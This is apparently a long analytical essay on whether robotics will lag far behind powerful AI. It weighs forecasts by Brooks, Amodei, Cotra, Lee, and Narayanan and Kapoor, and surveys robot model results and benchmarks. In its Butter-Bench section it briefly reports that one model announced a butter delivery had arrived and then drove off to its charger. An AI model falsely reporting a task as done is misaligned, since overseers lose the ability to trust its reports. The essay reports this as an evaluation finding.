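Brooks also disagrees with Amodei about whether games are useful practice for controlling robots. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he calls it "wacky" to spend millions learning a model of the world from video games, because programmers have already written that model into the game. He thinks current training treats robots like game characters and ignores their weight and the forces they exert. Amodei could reply that a game doesn't need perfect physics to teach a model to master unfamiliar controls, but the model would still get no practice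 at sensing touch, such as feeling an egg start to slip.

### Large robots near people

Even a humanoid with good hands could be dangerous to stand beside. People balance partly with springy tendons, while most humanoids use stiff bodies and powerful motors. When a humanoid stumbles, its motors add energy to steady it, and if it falls anyway, a fast-moving metal leg can hit someone. Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from a walking full-size humanoid.

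He warns against drawing comfort from small humanoids. If a robot doubles in height and keeps its proportions, its mass rises by a factor of:

2³ = 8

Brooks estimates that the energy needed to move it rises at least as much. The energy released in a simple fall rises even faster, because the heavier body also falls twice as far:

8 × 2 = 16

A commenter who appeared to work on Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, replied that motors and software can now imitate springs and that factories can keep robots in enclosed areas. The commenter called 24 months, or about late 2027, a "conservative timeline" for an industrial robot that can safely leave its enclosure. Brooks advised against expecting it soon.

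Companies can also make robots lighter or give them wheels. Brooks notes that a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed, but he expects wheels to become common. The danger of falling is therefore a much better argument against walking robots in homes than against robots in general, and it would delay Altman's streets full of humanoids more than his infrastructure robots.

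### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored himself every year since. He added a ten-year forecast for humanoids in March 2025. The assessments below come from his January 2026 scorecard and from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which he published in summer 2026.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
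| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hopes | Open; jointed hands have improved very slowly |
| A robot can get around almost any American home | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable product not before 2035 | No demonstration yet; both product dates may be too early |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early; he now expects it much later |
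| Robots carry packages from a vehicle to inside the front door | Deployed not before 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early; no plausible demonstration |
| Robot dexterity in regular use is still "pathetic" beside human hands | Beyond 2036 | Open; he expects it to hold even if robots improve markedly |

Brooks was right to reject early dates, but his good record is little help in estimating how late the robots will be. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is correct whether it happens in 2028 or 2100. He thinks he has been slightly too optimistic overall.

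Brooks made a riskier prediction in his September 2025 essay, that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. One such deployment before late 2035 would prove him wrong, although people could argue about what counts as minimal.

Brooks gives no date for powerful AI. Measured against Amodei's range of 2027 to 2029, human-level dexterity after 2036 would mean a lag of more than seven to nine years:

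2036 − 2029 = 7, and 2036 − 2027 = 9

Brooks's case for a long lag applies only to robots that need hands like ours. He is optimistic about specialized machines, such as grippers for fruit or small mechanical parts, and thinks they could open enormous markets. A lab leader who counts those machines as a robotics breakthrough could correctly predict an early date without contradicting him.

Brooks's general reason for expecting delays is historical. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argued in August 2026 that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years. He first attended a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987, and 39 years later Waymo still has a tiny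 share of the cars in San Francisco.

A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, and Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. His reply is too dismissive, because ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of users in under four years, far faster than his rule for software allows. However, people could use ChatGPT on phones and computers they already owned, whereas they would have to buy a household robot. His research estimate also comes from a period when people did all the research. If powerful AI designs robots, as Amodei expects, that history may be a poor guide to how long it will take to develop a better robotic hand, though it remains a better guide to how long manufacturing and adoption will take.

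### Minds without enough bodies

Cotra and Lee disagree about when "self-sufficient AI" will exist, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain themselves and multiply without people. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. He has also said that he wouldn't be surprised if AI were intelligent enough within ten years, but that it would have too few robot bodies.

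This endpoint is far more demanding than a useful household robot, so Lee's 50 years shouldn't be compared with Levine's five. Another of Lee's remarks offers a closer comparison. He thinks AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people can at a competitive cost.

Lee, who has reported on robots for years, thinks they always take longer than expected. Six years earlier he saw Starship's small wheeled robots delivering lunches at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects the reasons are repairs, human help and thin profit margins. Humanoids have many more parts that can break. Once somebody has a prototype with all the abilities of a person, he expects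 it to take another 10 to 20 years to get 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired robots into use.

Cotra thinks bad brains are a bigger problem than bad bodies, as she believes they were for self-driving cars. If AI becomes able to control today's humanoids, there may already be many of them, since she believes factories make about 10,000 a year and output is growing. She asked Lee whether one could extrapolate if production doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 and assuming that no robot ever breaks, the total would be:

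after 10 years: 10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10 million

after 14 years: 10,000 × (2¹⁴ − 1) ≈ 164 million

Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI civilization would need millions of bodies, so ten years of doubling could be enough for her forecast. Reaching Lee's 100 million would take about four years longer. They disagree more about whether today's robots are good enough for that doubling to start now than about how fast factories can grow. Lee accepts that production becomes predictable once growth begins, but a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't worth making in any quantity.

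He also expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest, such as climbing the telephone pole or being at the mine in Chile when a machine gets stuck. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could learn these remaining tasks through broad training, much as language models learned to write code and answer history questions at around the same time. She also thinks very advanced AI might avoid the shortage of robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

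Lee's view allows for a shorter lag than Brooks expects. Lee thinks cheap, reliable humanoids could do most tasks even with poor hands, perhaps after people redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

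## Essays that treat the physical world as a limit on AI

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI will have enough robots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei argues more broadly that the physical world would slow progress even if AI were far more capable than people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Most of the delays these essays describe would remain even if capable robots were available now, so someone who forecasts slow progress isn't necessarily forecasting a long robotics lag.

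### What more intelligence can't speed up

Amodei rejects two extreme views: that powerful AI would transform the world within days, and that missing data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better thinking would add very little. He takes the second, more pessimistic view seriously, partly because the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias have raised it. But he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

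To find a position in between, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot achieves little. Amodei wants people to ask the same thing about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He calls this the marginal return to intelligence. Once AI makes intelligence plentiful, something else will be in short supply, and he guesses at five limits:

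- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals live at a fixed speed, so an experiment on mice can take months. Scientists often need one result before they can design the next experiment, which means that a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum length. Amodei thinks the same is true of hardware.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
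- **Intrinsic complexity.** When three bodies such as stars orbit one another, small errors in a forecast grow exponentially. Vastly more computing power lets astronomers see only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. He assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect such constraints.
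- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei doesn't list a shortage of robots among the limits on AI. The AI he describes can run experiments by controlling laboratory robots, but it can also tell people which experiments to do, as a professor directs graduate students, so his argument doesn't depend on robots.

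Later in the essay he expects people to keep an advantage in the physical world "for a significant time". This is hard to reconcile with the lag of a year or two that he suggested to Patel sixteen months later. He may have shortened his estimate in between. But he also writes that the human economy may keep making sense "even a little past" the arrival of powerful AI, so he may not have meant a very long time in the first place.

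### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at the beginning. Over time AI could find ways around many of them, and only the physical laws are absolute. For example, AI could develop cell experiments that replace those on live animals, help build the bigger accelerator, or improve the science so that human trials become cheaper or less necessary.

Amodei works this out in most detail for biology, where he has done research. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and he thinks many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries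 don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei's main example of a discovery that people could have made earlier is CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of that time was a wait for data, which is on Amodei's own list of limits. Biologists recognized only in 2005 that the CRISPR sequences matched the DNA of viruses, and they needed a large stock of sequenced genomes to find the match. One famous success also can't show how many similar discoveries are waiting.

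Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. The length of the period matters because every experiment takes a certain time, and researchers need several rounds to learn what they can't deduce. Running more experiments at once speeds up progress but doesn't shorten any of them, so very few rounds fit in a single year.

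### The arithmetic of waiting

Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law to Patel in passing. Computer engineers use it to work out how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *s* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes *k* times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

If AI can't shorten a fraction *s* of the time a project takes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*, however fast AI does the rest. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires *s* to be less than a tenth. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, *s* can be at most about 9%.

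Anthropic's own work shows the effect. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that some of the company's engineers no longer wrote any code, but he estimated that coding models sped up the work overall by perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Writing code faster doesn't help much while other parts of the work take as long as before.

Amodei doesn't apply the formula to medicine, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a company takes ten years to develop a drug. Its staff spend four of those years on design, analysis and planning, and the other six go to laboratory work and to waiting for experiments, patients and officials. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster but nothing else changes, *s* is 0.6:

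1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/100) ≈ 1.66

The drug now takes about six years. Making the AI a million times faster than people would save only two more weeks.

Even if each drug took six years, AI could still increase discoveries tenfold by running ten times as many programs in parallel. But when one program depends on the result of another, they have to run in sequence. Ten of the old programs could run one after another in a century, while a decade has room for only one six-year program. To fit ten into a decade, each would have to take a year.

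Amodei assumes roughly a year for a drug that works very well. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and researchers need a huge study to detect such a small benefit, but a much smaller study is enough for a drug with a dramatic effect. Patel added that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, so a company that chose its drugs better would also waste fewer years on failures. In the formula, Amodei expects AI to reduce *s* as well as increase *k*.

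Amodei's evidence is that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, when he thinks two months would have been reasonable. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so nearly all of the time went to testing, manufacturing and review. But COVID was an unusually favorable case because the virus spread so quickly that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Trials of a drug that slows aging would have to run until people had aged. Amodei accepts this and hopes for biological markers that would show the effect early. He also notes that if AI doubled the human lifespan within the decade, it might be hard to tell by then.

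A commenter in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, thinks Amodei is too cautious and asks how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks he describes can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei doesn't claim that confidence, except about physical laws. He and the commenter disagree about how quickly AI would get around the bottlenecks, and both are guessing.

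### Getting a cure to everyone

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that there is a further delay between having a cure and curing people. He said it took a year and a half to get the COVID vaccine to everyone. In fact, 18 months after the first vaccinations, most people in the poorest countries hadn't had a dose. He also said the world has had a polio vaccine for 50 years and is still trying to eradicate the disease. The first polio vaccine actually dates from 1955, about 70 years ago.

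Amodei called polio the most difficult case and expects most of AI's benefits to spread far more easily. Polio still shows that some delays have little to do with either intelligence or robots. A volunteer can give the oral vaccine as a few drops in a child's mouth. It is harder to reach children in remote or violent places and persuade their parents, and even a perfectly dexterous robot would be no better at either.

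He also worried that AI could discover drugs so much faster that the approval process in rich countries would get "jammed up", since regulators designed it for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects. But he thinks market pressure in rich countries usually overcomes regulation eventually, because regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and can make companies a lot of money. In the 2024 essay he guessed that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

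### Decades instead of years

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less confident that good technology overcomes slow institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan asks how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold and answers "Over decades." He compares this to the electrification of factories, where owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and saw large gains only after they rearranged the whole factory.

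In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between a new capability and its effect on society. Researchers develop the capability, companies build it into products, users learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. The last is the least predictable because it often requires many people to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm caused by the failure to modernize.

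They also think AI tends to speed up the wrong parts of a job. Earlier software has already made many office tasks efficient, so speeding them up further doesn't shorten the whole process much. The bottlenecks are often regulations or other outside constraints, which in Amdahl's law amount to a large *s* that AI can't reduce.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on a given day. They present this as evidence that people adopt new capabilities slowly even when they have access to them. The statistic deserves some caution, because the obstacle in that case was having to choose the model from a menu. They also report that use rose dramatically once a product update, GPT-5, began choosing the model automatically.

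Amodei and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor agree more than their dates suggest. All three think that things other than intelligence will limit AI's effects even if AI keeps improving, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that their forecast would hold even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They disagree about whether very capable AI can get around slow institutions. Air traffic control is a good example for the pessimists, but it has little competition. A drug company that takes twice as long as its rivals loses money, so it has a reason to change that an air traffic authority doesn't.

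The two researchers had predicted that safety rules, such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices, would keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander argues that adoption will be faster than they expect. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superhuman levels within a few years. As a counterexample to the researchers' prediction, he cites an incident from July 2025, when the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler".

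The incident is good evidence that a company will skip testing when nobody requires it, but poor evidence about medicine, where a company can't legally sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. Regulation of robots falls somewhere in between. A factory has to satisfy safety inspectors, but 1X could take orders for a household robot without anything like a clinical trial. Slow institutions might therefore delay robots less than they delay drugs.

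Alexander also considers self-improving AI central to the dispute, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss it. They think a better-designed AI would face the same external bottlenecks. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. By September 2026 Amodei was describing an early form of self-improvement, with AI helping to build its successors.

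These essays also argue that the physical world slows progress in AI itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate, Cotra and Narayanan discussed why a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to meet real conditions before its developers can learn from its failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of the original essay, this implies that each generation of AI must wait until the previous one is in wide use. The same article mentions that an AI that becomes superhuman at coding might avoid this wait by acquiring general skills that let it advance in other areas with little feedback. Amodei's hope that models can learn robot control from games and simulators is a version of this idea.

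### The argument in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their timeline. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they repeated their case for slow economic effects. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had asked whether AI is normal. Thompson agreed with them about the economy so far. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI, employment and wages were rising.

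These figures can't yet show which of the two forecasts is right. Amodei starts his 5 to 10 years when powerful AI arrives, and in February 2026 he said it clearly hadn't. Both sides would expect an ordinary economy in May 2026. A later test may be more useful, because Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like 2025.

Thompson disagreed with them about danger, where they accept that slow adoption offers less protection. A criminal can use AI to break into a computer without waiting for an organization to approve the purchase. The physical world still hinders some attacks, since making a biological weapon requires materials, specialized equipment and knowledge that is hard to learn from text. Limits on AI's benefits can therefore be much stronger than limits on its harms, depending on how much of the harm requires a laboratory.

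*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow effects don't make a technology normal, since AI's impact may be gradual "at first" and still end up unlike anything before it. This is a fair point about the label, but it doesn't address the forecast of slow adoption. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize the opposite error of imagining AGI as a solvent that removes human institutions and leaves only progress.

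### What robots would and wouldn't speed up

"The physical world is slow" can mean several things. Cells, patients and machine parts take time to respond, so experiments are slow. Regulators and managers take time to decide, so institutions are slow. Some work is also delayed because there are too few people to do it and no robots that can.

Amodei's examples involve several kinds of limits. Cell culture growth depends on biology, drug approval depends on an institution, and vaccine delivery depends on factories, health workers and parents' trust. Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about institutions, and only Lee treats the shortage of robots as the main problem.

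The invented drug program shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose its six years outside design and planning consist of one year of laboratory handwork, three years of waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond, and two years of recruitment, approval and review. Robots do the handwork ten times faster, and in the last column institutions also work ten times faster. The table gives times in months.

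| Part of the program | Today | With powerful AI | With AI and robots | With AI, robots and faster institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, analysis and planning | 48 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory handwork | 12 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Waiting for cells, animals and patients | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Recruitment, approval and review | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Total | 120 | 72.5 | 61.7 | 40.1 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

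Robots save about eleven months and faster institutions save almost two years, but even with both, the program is only three times as fast as before. To make it ten times as fast, researchers would have to cut the three years of biological waiting to about eight months. Robots that work through the night don't shorten that wait, because the cells still take just as long to grow.

The numbers would be different for other kinds of research. Robots would help more in a field where preparing and testing samples takes most of the time. Robots could also run far more experiments at once. If they eventually build factories and laboratories, as Altman imagines in *The Gentle Singularity*, they would relieve shortages that the table leaves out.

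A short robotics lag is therefore compatible with slow progress. Amodei's own forecasts fit together in this way. He expects capable robots one or two years after powerful AI and a century of biology after 5 to 10 years, so scientists could have good robots for three to nine years before the century's worth of progress was complete:

5 − 2 = 3, and 10 − 1 = 9

Conversely, if robots came 20 years late, people could keep doing the manual work, and each drug in the example would take only about eleven months longer.

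Slow experiments affect the robotics lag more directly when they test robots. Engineers can't be sure that a robot hand will last a year until they have worn some out. Running the hand day and night might compress a year of wear into four months. If the third version is the first to last, testing alone takes a year, even if AI designs each version in an afternoon. That is all the time Amodei allows at the short end of his range.

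## Whether better general AI solves robot control

Amodei's estimate that robotics will lag by a year or two depends mostly on his expectation that broadly trained models will learn robot control as another skill. LeCun doubts this because he thinks current models don't understand how objects behave, and Brooks doubts it because they have no data on touch. Recent experiments give each side some support because controlling a robot involves both planning and movement. Planning includes deciding that a cup should go in the sink and noticing that a chair is in the way, while movement includes closing the fingers on the cup and carrying it there without breaking it. General models have become much better at planning and at writing the software that connects a robot to a computer, but there is far less evidence that these gains carry over to movement.

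### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model starts out as an ordinary AI model and learns to move afterwards. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Developers take a vision-language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text and images. It can pick out a mug in a photograph and answer that mugs go in the cupboard, but it can't move an arm.
2. People teleoperate robots through many tasks while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the operator's movements. Training adjusts the model until it produces similar movements from similar images and instructions.
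3. The trained model outputs movements in short bursts. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0 (2024), could send 50 commands a second and produced about a second of movement at a time. The robot carries out some or all of a burst, the cameras take new pictures, and the model produces the next one.
4. The robot practices. It attempts the task alone, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. Another network estimates whether each movement brought the robot closer to finishing, and further training favors the movements that did.

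A chatbot can take a minute to answer, but a robot holding a wet plate has to react within a fraction of a second. The largest and most capable models are often too slow for that.

Many developers therefore use two models. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a reasoning model plans the steps, follows the robot's progress on video and leaves movement to a separate action model. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) observe that robotics companies choose planning models much smaller than the best available. Figure's had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers infer that movement, not reasoning, limits demonstrations such as emptying a dishwasher. If so, a smarter planner wouldn't improve those demonstrations much.

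General AI can still help in other ways. It could give the action model a better starting point, or it could do the work of a robotics engineer, by building simulations and finding out why a robot failed. For Amodei's forecast to hold, at least one of these has to improve robots' movement a great deal.

### The data gap

Steve Newman, who writes about AI for Second Thoughts, points out that language models learned from the web and a substantial fraction of all the books ever written. A rough calculation shows how far robot data falls short of that. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 11.25 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 an hour:

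11.25 trillion ÷ 15,000 = 750 million hours

In November 2025 the robotics start-up Generalist AI reported one of the largest collections of robot data, 270,000 hours, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. The collection was about 1/2,800 of the reading time. If the company kept that pace for a year, it would have about 790,000 hours, or roughly a thousandth of the reading time.

An hour of camera images and joint positions contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Nobody knows how many hours of this data it takes to train a capable robot.

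Physical Intelligence has tested how well other data can fill the gap in robot training data. Its π0.5 model, released in April 2025, learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and the web. When the researchers left out the data from other robots, the model became clearly worse at chores. Without the web data, it did about as well at ordinary chores but was worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects.

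This experiment is close to a direct test of the disagreement, and its results favor the people who expect a long lag. General knowledge helped the robot find the right object, while experience from other robots helped it handle the object. The experiment used a small model from 2025, so a much stronger starting model might improve the robot's movement more.

Language can also make robot data easier to collect. Levine told Patel that once π0.5 was good enough, his team could improve it by standing next to the robot and telling it to pick up the cup, then put it in the sink. The model could learn from the words alone. This works only because the model can already follow ordinary instructions, so better general AI should make such coaching more useful.

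Google DeepMind is using a general model to help develop its robot control model. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, Gemini 4 Argon turned real camera scenes into thousands of varied practice sessions in simulation. Researchers combined these with real demonstrations to train Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon also helped them work out from video why a task had failed, and they tried the most promising fixes in simulation and on real robots.

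Amodei predicted that AI would improve robots in roughly this way, and Google began doing it before anyone had powerful AI by his definition. It's hard to say how much this approach helped, because Google trained the new model with Argon and didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without it. Lessons from simulation carry over to real objects only if the simulation is accurate.

### Robots in homes and factories

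Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that weren't in its training data, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms with mixed success. In a related experiment, the researchers varied the number of training homes and found that a model trained in about 100 did nearly as well as one trained in the test rooms themselves. This supports a short lag, because collecting data in a hundred homes is manageable. The chores were simple, though, such as putting dishes in a sink.

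The company's November 2025 model, π*0.6, also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. This more than doubled the amount of work it finished per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Few other published results cover such long runs, but the company chose the tasks and trained for them.

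A month later, Physical Intelligence's robots attempted Holson's household challenges. According to the headline of Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, robots "beat it in months". That is true in the sense that the company's robots completed challenges on camera, but they succeeded only about half the time.

Google DeepMind's robots have improved quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) paired a reasoning model with an action model in September 2025, but its systems before Gemini Robotics 2 moved only a humanoid's upper body, at a table. Gemini Robotics 2 added walking, crouching and reaching. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) that a smaller version can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Skill evidently carries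 over from one robot body to another, though she doesn't give success rates for the new bodies.

The skill doesn't carry over as easily between tasks. Developers trained Gemini Robotics 2 specifically for every task in the launch video, using teleoperation, video examples and simulation, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. The success rates below come from gmagazine and Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, which report Google DeepMind's own results.

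| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |
| Inserting parts precisely | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Packing various tools | Two-fingered gripper | 78.9% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |

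The robot fails more often at screwing in a light bulb than at unscrewing one. General knowledge can't explain the difference, because the robot has to recognize the same bulb and make the same twisting motion in both directions. Screwing the bulb in is probably harder because the threads have to meet at the right angle, which a person judges mostly by feel.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, which would raise a rate of 36% to between 47% and 72%.

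Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid then used the model on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said the model had improved a lot in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when it moved to the factory. The robot worked autonomously, but its developers had prepared it for the task.

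The reports don't give the number of attempts, which greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded 48 times out of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

Even a true rate of 96% is low for work with many steps. If each step succeeds independently 96% of the time, the chance of getting through 50 steps without an error is:

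0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 13%

A robot that notices each error and can try that step once more does far better. It fails at a step only if both attempts fail:

(1 − 0.04²)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Noticing mistakes therefore matters as much as making fewer of them, and a general model could help with noticing them. Google DeepMind's reasoning model doesn't yet do this reliably. gmagazine reports that when the model judged from video which fifth of a task the robot had reached, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

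Google DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said closing the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. A general-purpose robot needs to be both accurate and versatile, but Parada said developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in a particular job and a robot that can do many.

### A robot dog and some butter

These results don't isolate what general AI contributes, because the companies also added robot data. Two other experiments used language models without an action model.

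In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into a team with Claude and a team without, and asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half the time.

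Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed an incorrect claim it found online, discarded the easiest method and needed a hint from the organizers. But that team was faster at some tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The experiment involved only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't show how much Claude helps in general.

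Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, had failed to connect to the robot when it worked alone. In June 2026 Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reported a repeat with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved Claude's commands, but otherwise left it alone. They ran three trials. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

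| Who did the work | Time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Anthropic tested its own product, but the difference was too large to depend on fine judgments. The company hadn't tried to make Claude better at robotics, and the improvement came from general training, as one would expect if Amodei's argument is right.

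Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it toward home, but too clumsily to get it there. People using a controller could do this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting their next push. Amodei compares piloting a robot to playing a video game, and fetching the ball was the part of the test most like a game. Ilie and colleagues say that language models haven't solved robotics and that their tasks left out the harder, low-level parts of control. They think a current Claude model could very likely fetch the ball with more time and better supporting software, since a colleague with robotics experience had already written a program that worked.

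Butter-Bench tested planning in an office and home setting. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, asked six models to deliver butter using a small wheeled robot with no arms. Each model could drive the robot, take photographs, read a map and send messages. Sharrock and colleagues tested five parts of the errand separately, such as finding the package that needed refrigeration, and the whole delivery as a sixth task. Each model tried each task five times. Three people steered the same robot from a web page without knowing the building or the tasks in advance.

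| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of any model, 40%, compared with 95% for people. Most of the failures didn't involve fingers or touch. Grok 4 output a statement that the butter had arrived and started driving the robot to its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot back and forth to get a better view of a bag until it lost track of the robot's position. The model also scored 60% on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the robot drifted around a corner after repeated failed attempts.

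They also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version that Google had trained further for robots. The robot version scored only 27%, and they conclude that the extra training didn't help. The difference is four runs out of 30, too few to support that conclusion firmly.

Butter-Bench is a good reason not to assume that planning was solved in 2025, but it is a poor guide to late 2026. Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 37%, couldn't connect to the robot dog, and ten months later a successor did that and more in under ten minutes. In November 2026 Rachman and colleagues wrote that general-purpose frontier models had an "astonishing ability" to run robots. One of the writers worked on Gemini Robotics 2, so this is an insider's impression, not a test score.

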